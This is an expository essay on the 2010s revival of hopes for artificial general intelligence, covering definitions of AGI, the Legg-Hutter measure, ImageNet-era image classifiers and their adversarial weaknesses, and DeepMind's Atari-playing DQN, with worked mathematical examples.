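# The revival of hopes for artificial general intelligence in the 2010s, and the evidence for and against it

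## What general intelligence meant, and why few researchers pursued it by 2010

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to a machine that can learn and perform the range of cognitive tasks humans can. No such machine existed in 2010, and most people working on artificial intelligence (AI) were not trying to build one. Over the next few years, programs that learned from data began to match or beat people at sorting photographs, at old Atari video games and eventually at the board game Go. Some researchers and a few new laboratories saw these results as a reason to pursue AGI openly. Critics replied that each success was narrow, and that many such successes might not bring AGI any closer. Researchers now have the same argument about large language models, the text-trained programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

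### Deep Blue and the general aim

Narrow AI systems are built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. The usual example is IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) argue that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people had done a good deal of work on it.

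Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, had the same complaint about Watson, the IBM system that defeated two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in early 2011. To move Watson into insurance or call-centre work, engineers would have to reprogram much of it and people would have to score new data for it. Adams and colleagues compare this to performing brain surgery on a person each time she meets a new kind of task. In both cases the engineers do the adapting, whereas a person who takes up a new game adapts by herself. Adapting without such help is most of what "general" meant in this literature, and the first requirement Adams and colleagues adopt for a general system is that new tasks need no reprogramming.

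The founders of the field aimed for general intelligence from the start. They proposed a two-month workshop for ten people at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. Their premise, reprinted in Leike's (2016) doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, was that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They expected a significant advance that summer on at least one of several problems, including language, abstraction and machines that improve themselves. In 1965, Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky said that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

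Neither forecast came true. By the early 1970s the difficulty was clear, and funding agencies pressed researchers for useful applications instead. Hopes rose again in the early 1980s. Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project set ten-year goals that included casual conversation, and governments and companies invested in expert systems, programs that apply rules obtained from human specialists. That confidence collapsed by the end of the decade. By the 1990s AI researchers had a reputation for making promises they couldn't keep, and many stopped mentioning human-level machines.

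Leike, who was writing a thesis on general AI under Hutter and so had reason to feel the stigma himself, says that in the aftermath serious researchers avoided the subject for decades. He says the people who filled the void were mostly crackpots, who damaged its reputation further. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, looking back in 2018, thinks human-level intelligence was what drew most researchers into the field for its first sixty years, and that they fell short because the goal is very hard. The two accounts can both be right if people came for the general aim and then published on narrower problems such as speech recognition. They had decent reasons to do so besides embarrassment. Someone working on speech recognition could show that this year's system made fewer errors than last year's, and could sell it, but in 2010 nobody could show anything comparable for general intelligence.

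Some senior figures still supported the original goal. Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field, likened human-level AI to an unconquered mountain, and his *Routes to the Summit* uses climbing to tell much of AI's history. In 2005 he urged colleagues to stop building special-purpose systems and develop "educable" ones, which would start with modest built-in abilities and then learn any of the thousands of jobs that people do.

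### A name for the aim

Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper he presented in 1997. He was worried about an arms race, but hardly anyone noticed the paper. The phrase referred to systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can take over from people in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. Such systems need not be conscious or have any other competence the job does not require.

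The term then arose a second time. Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities and needed a good title. "Real AI" was too provocative. "Strong AI" already meant, in philosophy, a thesis of John Searle's about whether machines have minds, and "weak AI" seemed rude to the builders of a machine like Deep Blue. Goertzel asked friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later cofounded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it. He still thinks "general" is flawed, because any real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

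A small community formed around the name, with a workshop in 2006 and a regular conference from 2008. In October 2009 some of its members met in Knoxville, Tennessee, to draw up a roadmap. According to the paper by Adams and colleagues that came out of the meeting, the group began with neither a well-defined starting point nor an agreed destination, and thought there were nearly as many designs for a general system as there were researchers. They settled on human development from birth to adulthood as a stand-in for the path to general intelligence. To an outsider in 2010, this can't have looked like a field with results to build on.

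AGI has never had an agreed definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work (Kahn 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). Legg's working definition is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), from a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, takes a well-educated adult as the standard, while Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing machines with a representative sample of adults on ten mental faculties. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced in March 2026 that AGI had arrived, he was answering an interviewer whose test was only whether an AI could build a billion-dollar technology company. A machine could pass that test and fail most of the others,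 so a claim that AGI is near or has arrived means little unless we know which definition is being used.

### Neural networks and learning from reward

Two techniques produced most of the results that revived the general aim, and both were old by 2010.

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a picture. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds up the products, and passes on a simple function of the total (commonly the total itself if it is positive, and zero otherwise). Each later layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs, and the last layer's outputs might stand for "cat" and "dog". Deep learning means training networks with many such layers.

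Nobody sets the weights by hand. Training starts from random weights and a measure of error, $L$, which is large when the outputs are far from the right answers in the training data. Calculus gives the slope of the error with respect to each weight $w$, and gradient descent moves the weight a small step downhill:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Suppose a toy network has a single weight $w$, predicts $wx$, and is trained on one example in which $x = 2$ and the right answer is 6. With $w = 1$, the prediction is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope at that point is −16, so a learning rate of 0.05 raises $w$ to 1.8. The prediction improves to 3.6 and the error drops to 5.76. After enough repetitions, $w$ settles at 3. A large network adjusts millions of weights at once in the same way. The procedure isn't specific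 to pictures, which was part of its appeal, but it doesn't guarantee that weights which fit the training data will capture what the trainer had in mind.

That kind of training needs right answers to compare with, but reinforcement learning does not. Instead, the learner, or agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a number, the reward, and the agent sends back an action. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions given what has happened so far, and the policy's value is the total reward expected from following it.

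Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a coin game. In every round the player guesses how many heads will come up on two coins, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, always guessing one head wins half the time, while always guessing zero (or always two) wins a quarter of the time. If the coins are heavily biased, a better policy is to keep count of the results and adjust the guesses.

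A policy is harder to judge when rewards come late. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round and sticks with it, while another spends 80 rounds experimenting, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 every round. After 100 rounds the cautious agent leads by 90 to 36, but the experimenter catches up at round 640 and stays ahead. Which agent is better depends on how many rounds one counts. Researchers often handle this with a discount factor that shrinks distant rewards. At a factor of 0.95 per step, a reward of 0.7 ten steps away is worth about 0.42 now. Leike notes that there is no general answer to how long an agent should keep experimenting. Some experiments also lead into traps from which the agent cannot recover.

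### The Legg-Hutter measure

With this vocabulary Legg and Hutter tried to say exactly what "general" means. They went through dozens of informal definitions of intelligence and distilled them into one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, with the Greek capital upsilon, is the universal intelligence of the agent $\pi$. The formula treats an agent simply as a policy; what goes on inside it makes no difference.
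- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward after any history. Since the environment hands out the rewards, it also fixes the goal. Chess is one $\mu$ and the coin game is another.
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. (The cap keeps the sums finite, so the formula needs no discount factor.)
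- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the value from the last paragraphs: the total reward one should expect $\pi$ to collect in $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A long random string generally has no description much shorter than itself.

The sum runs over infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight for every extra bit needed to describe it, so one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Simple environments count for more because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Nearly everyone would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although Legg and Hutter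 give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. They think an intelligent agent should predict the simpler pattern, and under this weighting agents that do so score higher on average.

An agent also needs breadth to score well. Deep Blue's expected reward is very high when $\mu$ is chess, but chess is a fairly complex environment and so has a small weight, and Deep Blue gets almost no reward in nearly every other environment. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that records which action has worked best after each observation, takes that action nine times in ten, and otherwise acts at random. This learner picks up simple regularities in nearly every environment, so it scores higher than Deep Blue. Legg and Hutter intended this result, though it is odd to anyone impressed by chess. They are much less sure how people would score. Much of the human brain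 is specialised for human senses, and they allow that a person might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms. So $\Upsilon$ does not measure AGI in the everyday sense of matching the range of things people can do.

Nobody can compute it, either. Proving that a program is the shortest one that does a job requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those may run forever, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that are merely slow. Legg and Hutter accept this and say they have offered a definition, leaving a practical test for later. They suggest running an agent through a large sample of environments and replacing $K$ with a computable quantity that also counts running time. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) attempted such a test, on the grounds that the original measure is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

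Other objections concern the weights. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) points out that the simplest problems dominate the sum, and that complexity is a poor substitute for difficulty. Legg and Hutter had anticipated the second point, because an intricate environment that pays full reward whatever the agent does is complex but trivially easy. They kept complexity anyway because they wanted to reward good use of Occam's razor. Leike's objection, that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, seems more damaging. Legg and Hutter had argued that changing the language shifts $K$ by at most a constant, which should be small for reasonable choices. But the weights depend exponentially on $K$, so a shift of 10 bits changes a weight about a thousandfold. Leike proved that with a badly chosen language, even the theoretical agent that is supposed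 to maximise $\Upsilon$ misbehaves drastically, and he concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". The idea that generality means doing well across many environments probably survives these objections, but without a neutral way to measure it.

### From particular tasks to general ability

Without a usable measure, anyone who wanted to argue about progress toward AGI in the 2010s had to argue from particular tasks. This works tolerably well for people, whose scores on the short puzzles in IQ tests predict how they will do in school and in other demanding pursuits. Legg and Hutter explain that the same inference may fail for machines, because it assumes that the test-taker is not just a collection of special algorithms for answering IQ questions. A computer could be just such a collection, scoring respectably but being almost useless for anything else. Adams and colleagues quote a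 related warning from John Laird and Robert Wray that a design that meets some of the requirements for general intelligence may not extend to the rest without losing what it already has.

Still, success on particular tasks should sometimes count as evidence of general intelligence. A learning method that masters dozens of tasks its designers had not prepared it for, without any changes from them, seems to be better evidence than a chess program, and under Legg and Hutter's definition it is. François Chollet's rival measure, from 2019, depends instead on how efficiently the system acquired each skill. The dispute over the systems of the 2010s is about when success on particular tasks is evidence of progress toward general ability, and when it shows only that engineers with enough data and computing power can master one more task.

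## Image recognition after 2012, and what the networks had learned to see

The revival began with a contest in labelling photographs. ImageNet is a collection of over 15 million pictures from the web, which paid workers sorted into roughly 22,000 categories. From 2010 its organisers ran a yearly competition on 1,000 of these categories, with about 1.2 million pictures for training. Labelling photographs is a narrow task, but the 2012 winner mattered to people interested in general intelligence because its designers had built in almost no knowledge of what the objects look like.

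### From pixels to a label

A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high is a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. In an ordinary neural network, every unit in the first layer has a separate weight for each of those numbers. A convolutional network instead slides small filters across the picture. Each filter is a grid of weights, covering 11 by 11 pixels in the 2012 network. At each position, the program multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. If the weights are positive on the left half of the filter and negative on the right, the total is large wherever a bright area on the left meets a dark one on the right, and close to zero on a blank wall. The totals map where that kind of edge occurs.

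Gradient descent sets the weights, so nobody has to decide in advance that edges matter. The 2012 network ended up with 96 filters in its first layer, which respond to edges and stripes at various angles and to blobs of colour. Later layers slide their filters over the maps from the layer before, and so can respond to combinations of edges over a wider area. Between some layers, a step called pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which makes the exact position of a pattern matter less. After five convolutional layers, three ordinary layers turn the maps into a score $s_i$ for each category, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

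$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Because each filter is reused across the whole picture, the first layer needs only about 35,000 weights for its 96 filters. Separate weights for each of its 290,400 outputs would come to about 44 billion. The saving depends on assuming that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, count these assumptions as prior knowledge that makes up for missing data. This knowledge is about pictures in general, though, and applies equally well whatever objects they show.

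By contrast, the 2010 winners ran each picture through formulas that experts had written to describe local edges and textures, and used learning only to sort the results into categories. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall in a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper that most vision researchers thought a good system had to come from a detailed understanding of the task. The leading vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

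### The 2012 result and the fall in error

The contest allowed five guesses per picture and counted an error if the right label was not among them. Krizhevsky and colleagues had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The 15.3% is slightly flattering because it comes from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had also trained on the larger ImageNet collection. Five networks trained on the contest's own pictures got 16.4% and a single one got about 18.2%, and either result would still have won easily.

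Researchers had trained networks with several layers in the 1980s, but had trouble with deep ones, and many concluded that training a deep network from random starting weights was too hard. Krizhevsky and colleagues say this was wrong, and that deep networks had needed far more labelled data and far more computation. ImageNet supplied the data, and the computation came from graphics processors, video-game chips that can do a great many multiplications at once. Two of these chips, with 3 gigabytes of memory each, took five or six days to go through the training pictures about 90 times.

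Even 1.2 million pictures were too few to determine 60 million weights, so the network tended to fit the training set too closely. Krizhevsky and colleagues countered this by training on shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures, and by switching off a random half of the units in two layers at every step, so that no unit could rely on particular others. They also wrote that their experiments suggested the results could be improved just by waiting for faster processors and bigger datasets. For anyone hoping for general intelligence, this may have been the most important sentence in the paper, because it suggested that progress no longer depended on new ideas about vision.

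For the next few years the prediction did very well. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, report that most teams had switched to convolutional networks by 2013, when the winning error was 11.7%, and that it fell to 6.7% in 2014. It was 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the organisers then retired the classification contest. (Speech recognition moved to deep networks at about the same time as vision, and Google began switching its translation service to them in 2016.)

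### One annotator's 5.1%

In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, a paper by a Microsoft team, reported an error rate of 4.94% on this contest. The team called it the first published result to surpass humans, whose error rate was 5.1%.

The 5.1% human error rate came from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues, who ran the contest, built a web page that showed a picture beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example photographs for each category. The better of their two annotators practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, at about one a minute. The second, who had practised on 100, got 12.0% of 258 pictures wrong. With a sample of 1,500, chance alone could move the human figure by about a percentage point either way, so the network's 4.94% is effectively a tie with one well-practised person.

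Russakovsky and colleagues compared the mistakes of the better annotator with those of GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner. Over a third of the annotator's errors were confusions between similar kinds of animal (the contest includes more than 120 breeds of dog), and about a quarter came from not realising that a category was on the list. GoogLeNet made fewer errors of both kinds. But about a fifth of its errors involved small or thin objects, such as a quill in someone's hand, and 13% involved photographs with a colour filter. It also had trouble with sketches, statues and plush toys. The annotator made almost no errors of these kinds.

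The Microsoft team said their result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects. The claim of superhuman vision was therefore true only in a limited sense. A network had caught up with a person on a test that rewards telling breeds of terrier apart, after that person had studied for it.

### Adversarial and fooling images

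The error rate doesn't show how a network gets its answers. If the dogs in the training photographs are usually on grass, a network might call something a dog partly because it is on grass. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't what the task is meant to test. In a test set drawn from the same source, the dogs are usually on grass too, so the test can't expose the shortcut. Several groups therefore made pictures designed to expose shortcuts.

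Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would make a network give a wrong label of their choosing:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $x$ is the picture, written as $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, $r$ is the change, $f$ is the network's label and $l$ is the wrong label. Finding $r$ takes much the same calculus as training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. Szegedy and colleagues found such a change for every picture they tried. In their examples for AlexNet, the 2012 network, quite different photographs were all labelled as ostriches after the change. The average change was 0.0065 on the scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 brightness levels on an ordinary screen and hard for anyone to notice. Such pictures are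 called adversarial examples, and people later found comparable weaknesses in programs that play Go.

Random noise does not have this effect. In a test on handwritten digits, random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in a network with two hidden layers, while tailored changes averaging 0.058 made it misclassify every digit. The network also shared some weak points with a second, larger one, and misclassified 20.3% of the digits that had been altered to fool it.

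A rough calculation shows how such small changes can matter. A single linear unit with 150,528 inputs might have weights of size 0.01. Moving one input by one brightness level (1/255), up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, adds only about 0.00004 to the unit's output. Doing this to every input raises the output by 5.9, which under softmax multiplies the odds of the label by more than 300. Random moves of the same size would mostly cancel, typically shifting the output by about 0.015. Goodfellow and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that simple linear classifiers have the same problem, so depth is not the cause. They took the results to suggest that even classifiers with excellent test scores do not learn the true concepts behind the labels.

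Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, started instead from images that depicted nothing. For each of the 1,000 categories, their program kept the image that AlexNet had so far labelled with the most confidence. It repeatedly mutated one of these images at random and replaced any that the mutant outscored. They had hoped this would produce recognisable objects. After 5,000 rounds the typical image had a confidence of 88.1%, about what a real photograph gets, but most looked like abstract patterns. Many did contain a feature of the labelled object. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" was a grid of buttons. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the repeated features, the confidence often dropped a little, which suggests that the repetition had raised it. They took this as a sign that the networks learn local features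 more than the overall structure of an object.

One remedy is to retrain the network with the fooling pictures labelled as a separate category. This worked fairly well for ImageNet, where the network's typical confidence in newly bred pictures fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. It failed for a network that classified handwritten digits, even after 15 rounds of retraining. AlexNet had to spread its probability over 1,000 categories and could not answer "none of these", which is a reasonable defence of its wrong labels but a weaker one of confidences above 99%.

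### Texture and shape

By 2018 some researchers suspected, more specifically, that the networks relied on texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People saw each image for three tenths of a second and then picked one of 16 categories. Four networks classified the same images.

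Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, AlexNet 42.9%, and ResNet-50, a smaller relative of the 2015 contest winner, 22.1%. Both networks chose the texture more often, usually labeling the cat in elephant skin an elephant. Many of the images were hard for people and networks alike.

Much of this comes from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that saw only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and could not relate one patch to another. Its five guesses included the right label for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. If patches that small are enough for that, a network has little need to learn shapes to do well in the contest. They then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a clue, and trained ResNet-50 on the result. It now chose shape over texture 81%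 of the time. It also coped better with nearly every kind of distortion they tried, although it had trained on none of them. On ordinary photographs its first guess was right 60% of the time, compared with 76% after ordinary training, but training on both sets and then briefly on the ordinary one removed that loss.

Both sides of the argument about general intelligence can cite this experiment. The network's design evidently did not prevent it from learning shape, which counts against critics who thought the limitation was built in. But people had to identify the network's reliance on texture as a mistake and build a new dataset to correct it, much as IBM's engineers would have had to rework Watson for a new job.

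### New photographs

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested networks on ordinary photographs rather than adversarial or repainted ones, which someone who only wants to sort holiday photographs might reasonably ignore. They collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website and roughly the same period as the ImageNet originals, had workers check the labels under the same instructions, and ran old and new networks on the new photographs.

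Every network did worse, by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one went from 82.9% right at the first guess to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. Measured by five guesses, the best network of 2018 lost about five years of progress. The obvious explanation was that a decade of researchers had tuned their networks to one much-used test set. If so, the newest networks should have lost the most and the rankings should have changed, but the rankings hardly moved, and the scores fell close to a straight line:

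$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

The slope is above 1, so each point gained on the old pictures came with a gain of slightly more than a point on the new ones, which means the progress of those years was real. Recht and colleagues think the new photographs were slightly harder, because they could recover the old scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidates. They also think claims of human-level performance look different when a small change in how people select photographs can lower scores by more than ten points.

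Larger changes to the images reduced accuracy more. For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues collected pictures of objects with random backgrounds, rotations and camera angles, so that a network could not use the usual setting as a clue. Performance dropped by 40–45% compared with other benchmarks. That figure probably exaggerates the difficulty of the visual world at large. *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020) notes that the dataset is itself biased, since it consists of indoor objects that people can pick up and move. Still, people can recognize a chair lying on its side without studying a new set of training photographs.

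### Real patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave the most interesting defence of the networks. They altered pictures imperceptibly until a network gave the wrong label, say "cat" for a dog, and then recorded that label as the correct one. A new network trained only on these pictures, which look mislabelled to a person, classified ordinary, unaltered photographs far better than chance. The faint patterns added to the dog pictures must therefore also occur in pictures of real cats.

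Networks are trained to predict labels, and these patterns, which Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features, predict them well, even though a tiny change to the picture can reverse them. This would also explain why a picture altered to fool one network often fools another, since both have learned the same patterns from similar data. On this view, it is a mistake to expect a network to use only features that people can see when its training doesn't require it to.

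Preetum Nakkiran argued that some adversarial examples really are bugs, caused by limited data, overfitting or wrong labels, according to the survey of the debate in *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023). The survey also describes work in which non-robust features helped with the task a network had trained on but did poorly when researchers reused them for other tasks. If that holds up, it matters more for general intelligence than the dispute about bugs, because reusing what one has learned is a large part of what "general" means. The cause of adversarial examples is still disputed, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that networks represent more features than they have units, so the features interfere with one another.

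Ilyas and colleagues seem to answer the charge that networks rely on meaningless noise. However, they give up the idea that networks recognise objects the way people do, and many of the hopes of 2012 had rested on something like it.

### What larger models and more data changed

Networks have become much more robust to natural changes since 2019. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million pictures and their captions on the web instead of from ImageNet's labels. CLIP and an older network both scored 76% on ImageNet, but on ObjectNet CLIP scored about 72% and the older network about 33%. The same year, Geirhos and colleagues found that the best networks had caught up with people on most of the study's distorted pictures, although networks and people still tended to get different pictures wrong. The preference for texture also shrank. In 2023 a Google network with 22 billion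 parameters chose the shape over the texture 87% of the time.

Critics who treated texture bias or the ObjectNet result as a permanent limit of deep learning were therefore mistaken. It is less clear how much of the gain is generalization in the critics' sense. CLIP's 400 million training pictures from the web probably included plenty of sketches, statues and overturned chairs, so a test that differs from ImageNet may resemble what CLIP was trained on. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey of models that take both pictures and text, warns that models that do well on everyday photographs may still do much worse on less familiar inputs, such as medical images, charts or scenes in unusual lighting. When a test makes a small edit that should change the answer, such as swapping the colours of two objects, the models often give the same answer as before.

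Adversarial robustness has improved much less. The most successful defence is to generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network the right labels for them. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tests several classifiers built to resist attack, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255. One of the better classifiers was right on 79.1% of the unaltered photographs and 53.1% of the attacked ones, and another fell from 75.3% to 38.8%. Both did far better than AlexNet, which Szegedy and colleagues could fool on any picture they chose, but people would hardly notice the changes that fooled them. The defence also reduces accuracy on unaltered images, which is the subject of *VanillaBench* (2026). The first classifier's 79.1% is below the 82.9% that Recht and colleagues measured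 on the original test set for an undefended network from 2018.

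## One learning method for many Atari games, from 2013

The ImageNet networks learned from pictures labelled with the right answer, but a video game supplies only a score, which may change long after the move that earned the points. Learning to play one therefore takes reinforcement learning, which had a poor record with neural networks. In 2013 DeepMind, a London start-up that Google bought the following year, combined the two successfully. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a convolutional network to play seven games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, from little more than the pixels on the screen and the score. They called it a deep Q-network, or DQN.

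The famous precedent was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s that reached superhuman play through reinforcement learning with a small neural network. Attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers went less well, and many researchers decided that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice force a program to try new positions. Others showed that a network's weights could grow without ever settling when it learned by the method DQN would later use. Most of the field went back to simpler linear methods. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that people who wrote game programs generally thought neural networks were too slow and inaccurate, and that many master's theses had confirmed this.

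The seven games came from the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets learning programs play dozens of Atari games. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) give three reasons for using these games: they are varied enough to require general competence, people find them challenging, and an independent party made them, so researchers could not have tailored them to a favoured method. The benchmark resembles Legg and Hutter's measure on a small, practical scale, testing one agent in many environments with the game's score as the reward.

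### How DQN learns

An Atari screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high. DQN converts it to greyscale, shrinks it and crops it to 84 by 84 pixels. A single screen doesn't show which way a ball is moving, so the input is the last four processed screens stacked together, or 28,224 numbers. Two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 256 units process this input. The final layer has one output for each of the game's 4 to 18 available actions.

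Each output is an estimate of $Q(s,a)$, the discounted reward a player can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and playing as well as possible from then on. DQN computes the values of all actions in a single run, whereas some earlier networks took the action as an input and had to run once for every action. DQN usually takes the action with the highest value. It chooses an action on every fourth frame and repeats it on the frames in between, which lets it play about four times as many games for the same computation.

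Nobody knows the true value of a move in Breakout, so DQN has to train on a substitute. After a move it has the reward $r$ and the next situation $s'$. If all its estimates were perfect, the value of the move would equal, on average, the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. This relation is the Bellman equation, and it supplies the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

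where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. (When the game has ended, the target is just $r$.) Suppose a move earns a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the best next action has an estimated value of 2.0. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 2.0 = 2.98. If the current estimate for the move is 2.50, the error is 0.48. A simple learner that keeps a table, with one entry for each action in each situation, moves the entry part of the way. With a step size of 0.1, the new entry is 2.50 + 0.1 × 0.48 = 2.548. Over many games such corrections pass value backwards, from the moment the score changes to the moves that led up to it.

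A table is impractical for Atari because nearly every new screen would need its own entry, and learning about one screen would not help with any other. DQN instead adjusts the network's weights by gradient descent to reduce the squared error. The network uses the same weights for every screen, so a correction for one also changes the estimates for others. This lets it make useful estimates for screens it has not seen before, but it also makes training unstable, and most of the remaining parts of DQN are meant to reduce that instability.

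Even a table-based learner needs exploration, because a player that always takes the action with the highest estimate may never find a better one. DQN starts by acting entirely at random, reduces the share of random moves to one in ten over the first million frames, and keeps it there.

Experience replay addresses two problems with training on frames in the order they arrive. Successive frames are nearly identical, so training on them in sequence repeats the same lesson. The network's choices also determine its next training data. If it currently favours moving left, most of its new experience comes from the left of the screen, which can lock in a bad policy or make the weights diverge. DQN therefore stores each step (the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation) in a memory of the most recent million frames, and trains on batches of 32 steps drawn from it at random. A batch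 mixes moments from many plays of the game, and one step can be used in many updates. The memory is crude, because it treats a rare success like any other frame and eventually overwrites it. However, *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), DeepMind's own account of the work, reports that performance deteriorated severely without replay.

The 2015 version of DQN added a target network, a second copy of the network that computes the targets. The copy's weights stay frozen for a fixed number of steps, and then the program replaces them with the current ones. Without it, the program computes targets with the same weights it is adjusting, so an update can move the target along with the estimate. Suppose, in the example, that an update raises the estimate from 2.50 to 2.548. Because the next screen looks much the same, the update might also raise the best next value from 2.0 to 2.05.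 The target would then rise from 2.98 to about 3.03, and the error would still be about 0.48. With the frozen copy, the target stays at 2.98 and the error shrinks to about 0.43.

During training, DQN also counts every gain in score as 1 and every loss as −1. Scores differ enormously from game to game, and this allows the same learning rate in every game. The drawback is that a large gain counts the same as a small one.

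The table-based method provably finds the right values under suitable conditions. Mnih and colleagues had no such proof for a network and could only report that training never diverged in their seven games. Rawat (2026) writes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that general guarantees of this kind are still missing for methods that don't rely on tables.

### Seven games and then 49

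To compare games with different scoring, Kumaran and Hassabis use a normalized score that puts random play at 0% and a human player at 100%:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{DQN's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

Applied to the average scores in the 2013 paper, the formula gives these results:

| Game | Random | Human | DQN | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 31 | 168 | 560% |
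| Pong | −20.4 | −3 | 20 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 368 | 470 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 7,456 | 4,092 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 3,690 | 581 | 11% |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 18,900 | 1,952 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 28,010 | 1,705 | 6% |

DQN's scores averaged 143% of the human's across the seven games, but it scored below the human in four of them. Breakout alone accounts for more than half of the sum of the seven percentages. Mnih and colleagues describe DQN's performance on Beam Rider as close to human, which is a generous description of 53%. They attribute the weak results to the need for strategies that extend over a long time in those games.

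The human scores also need some caution. Mnih and colleagues call their player an expert, but the figures are median scores after about two hours of play on each game, and the player's median result at Pong was a three-point loss to the console.

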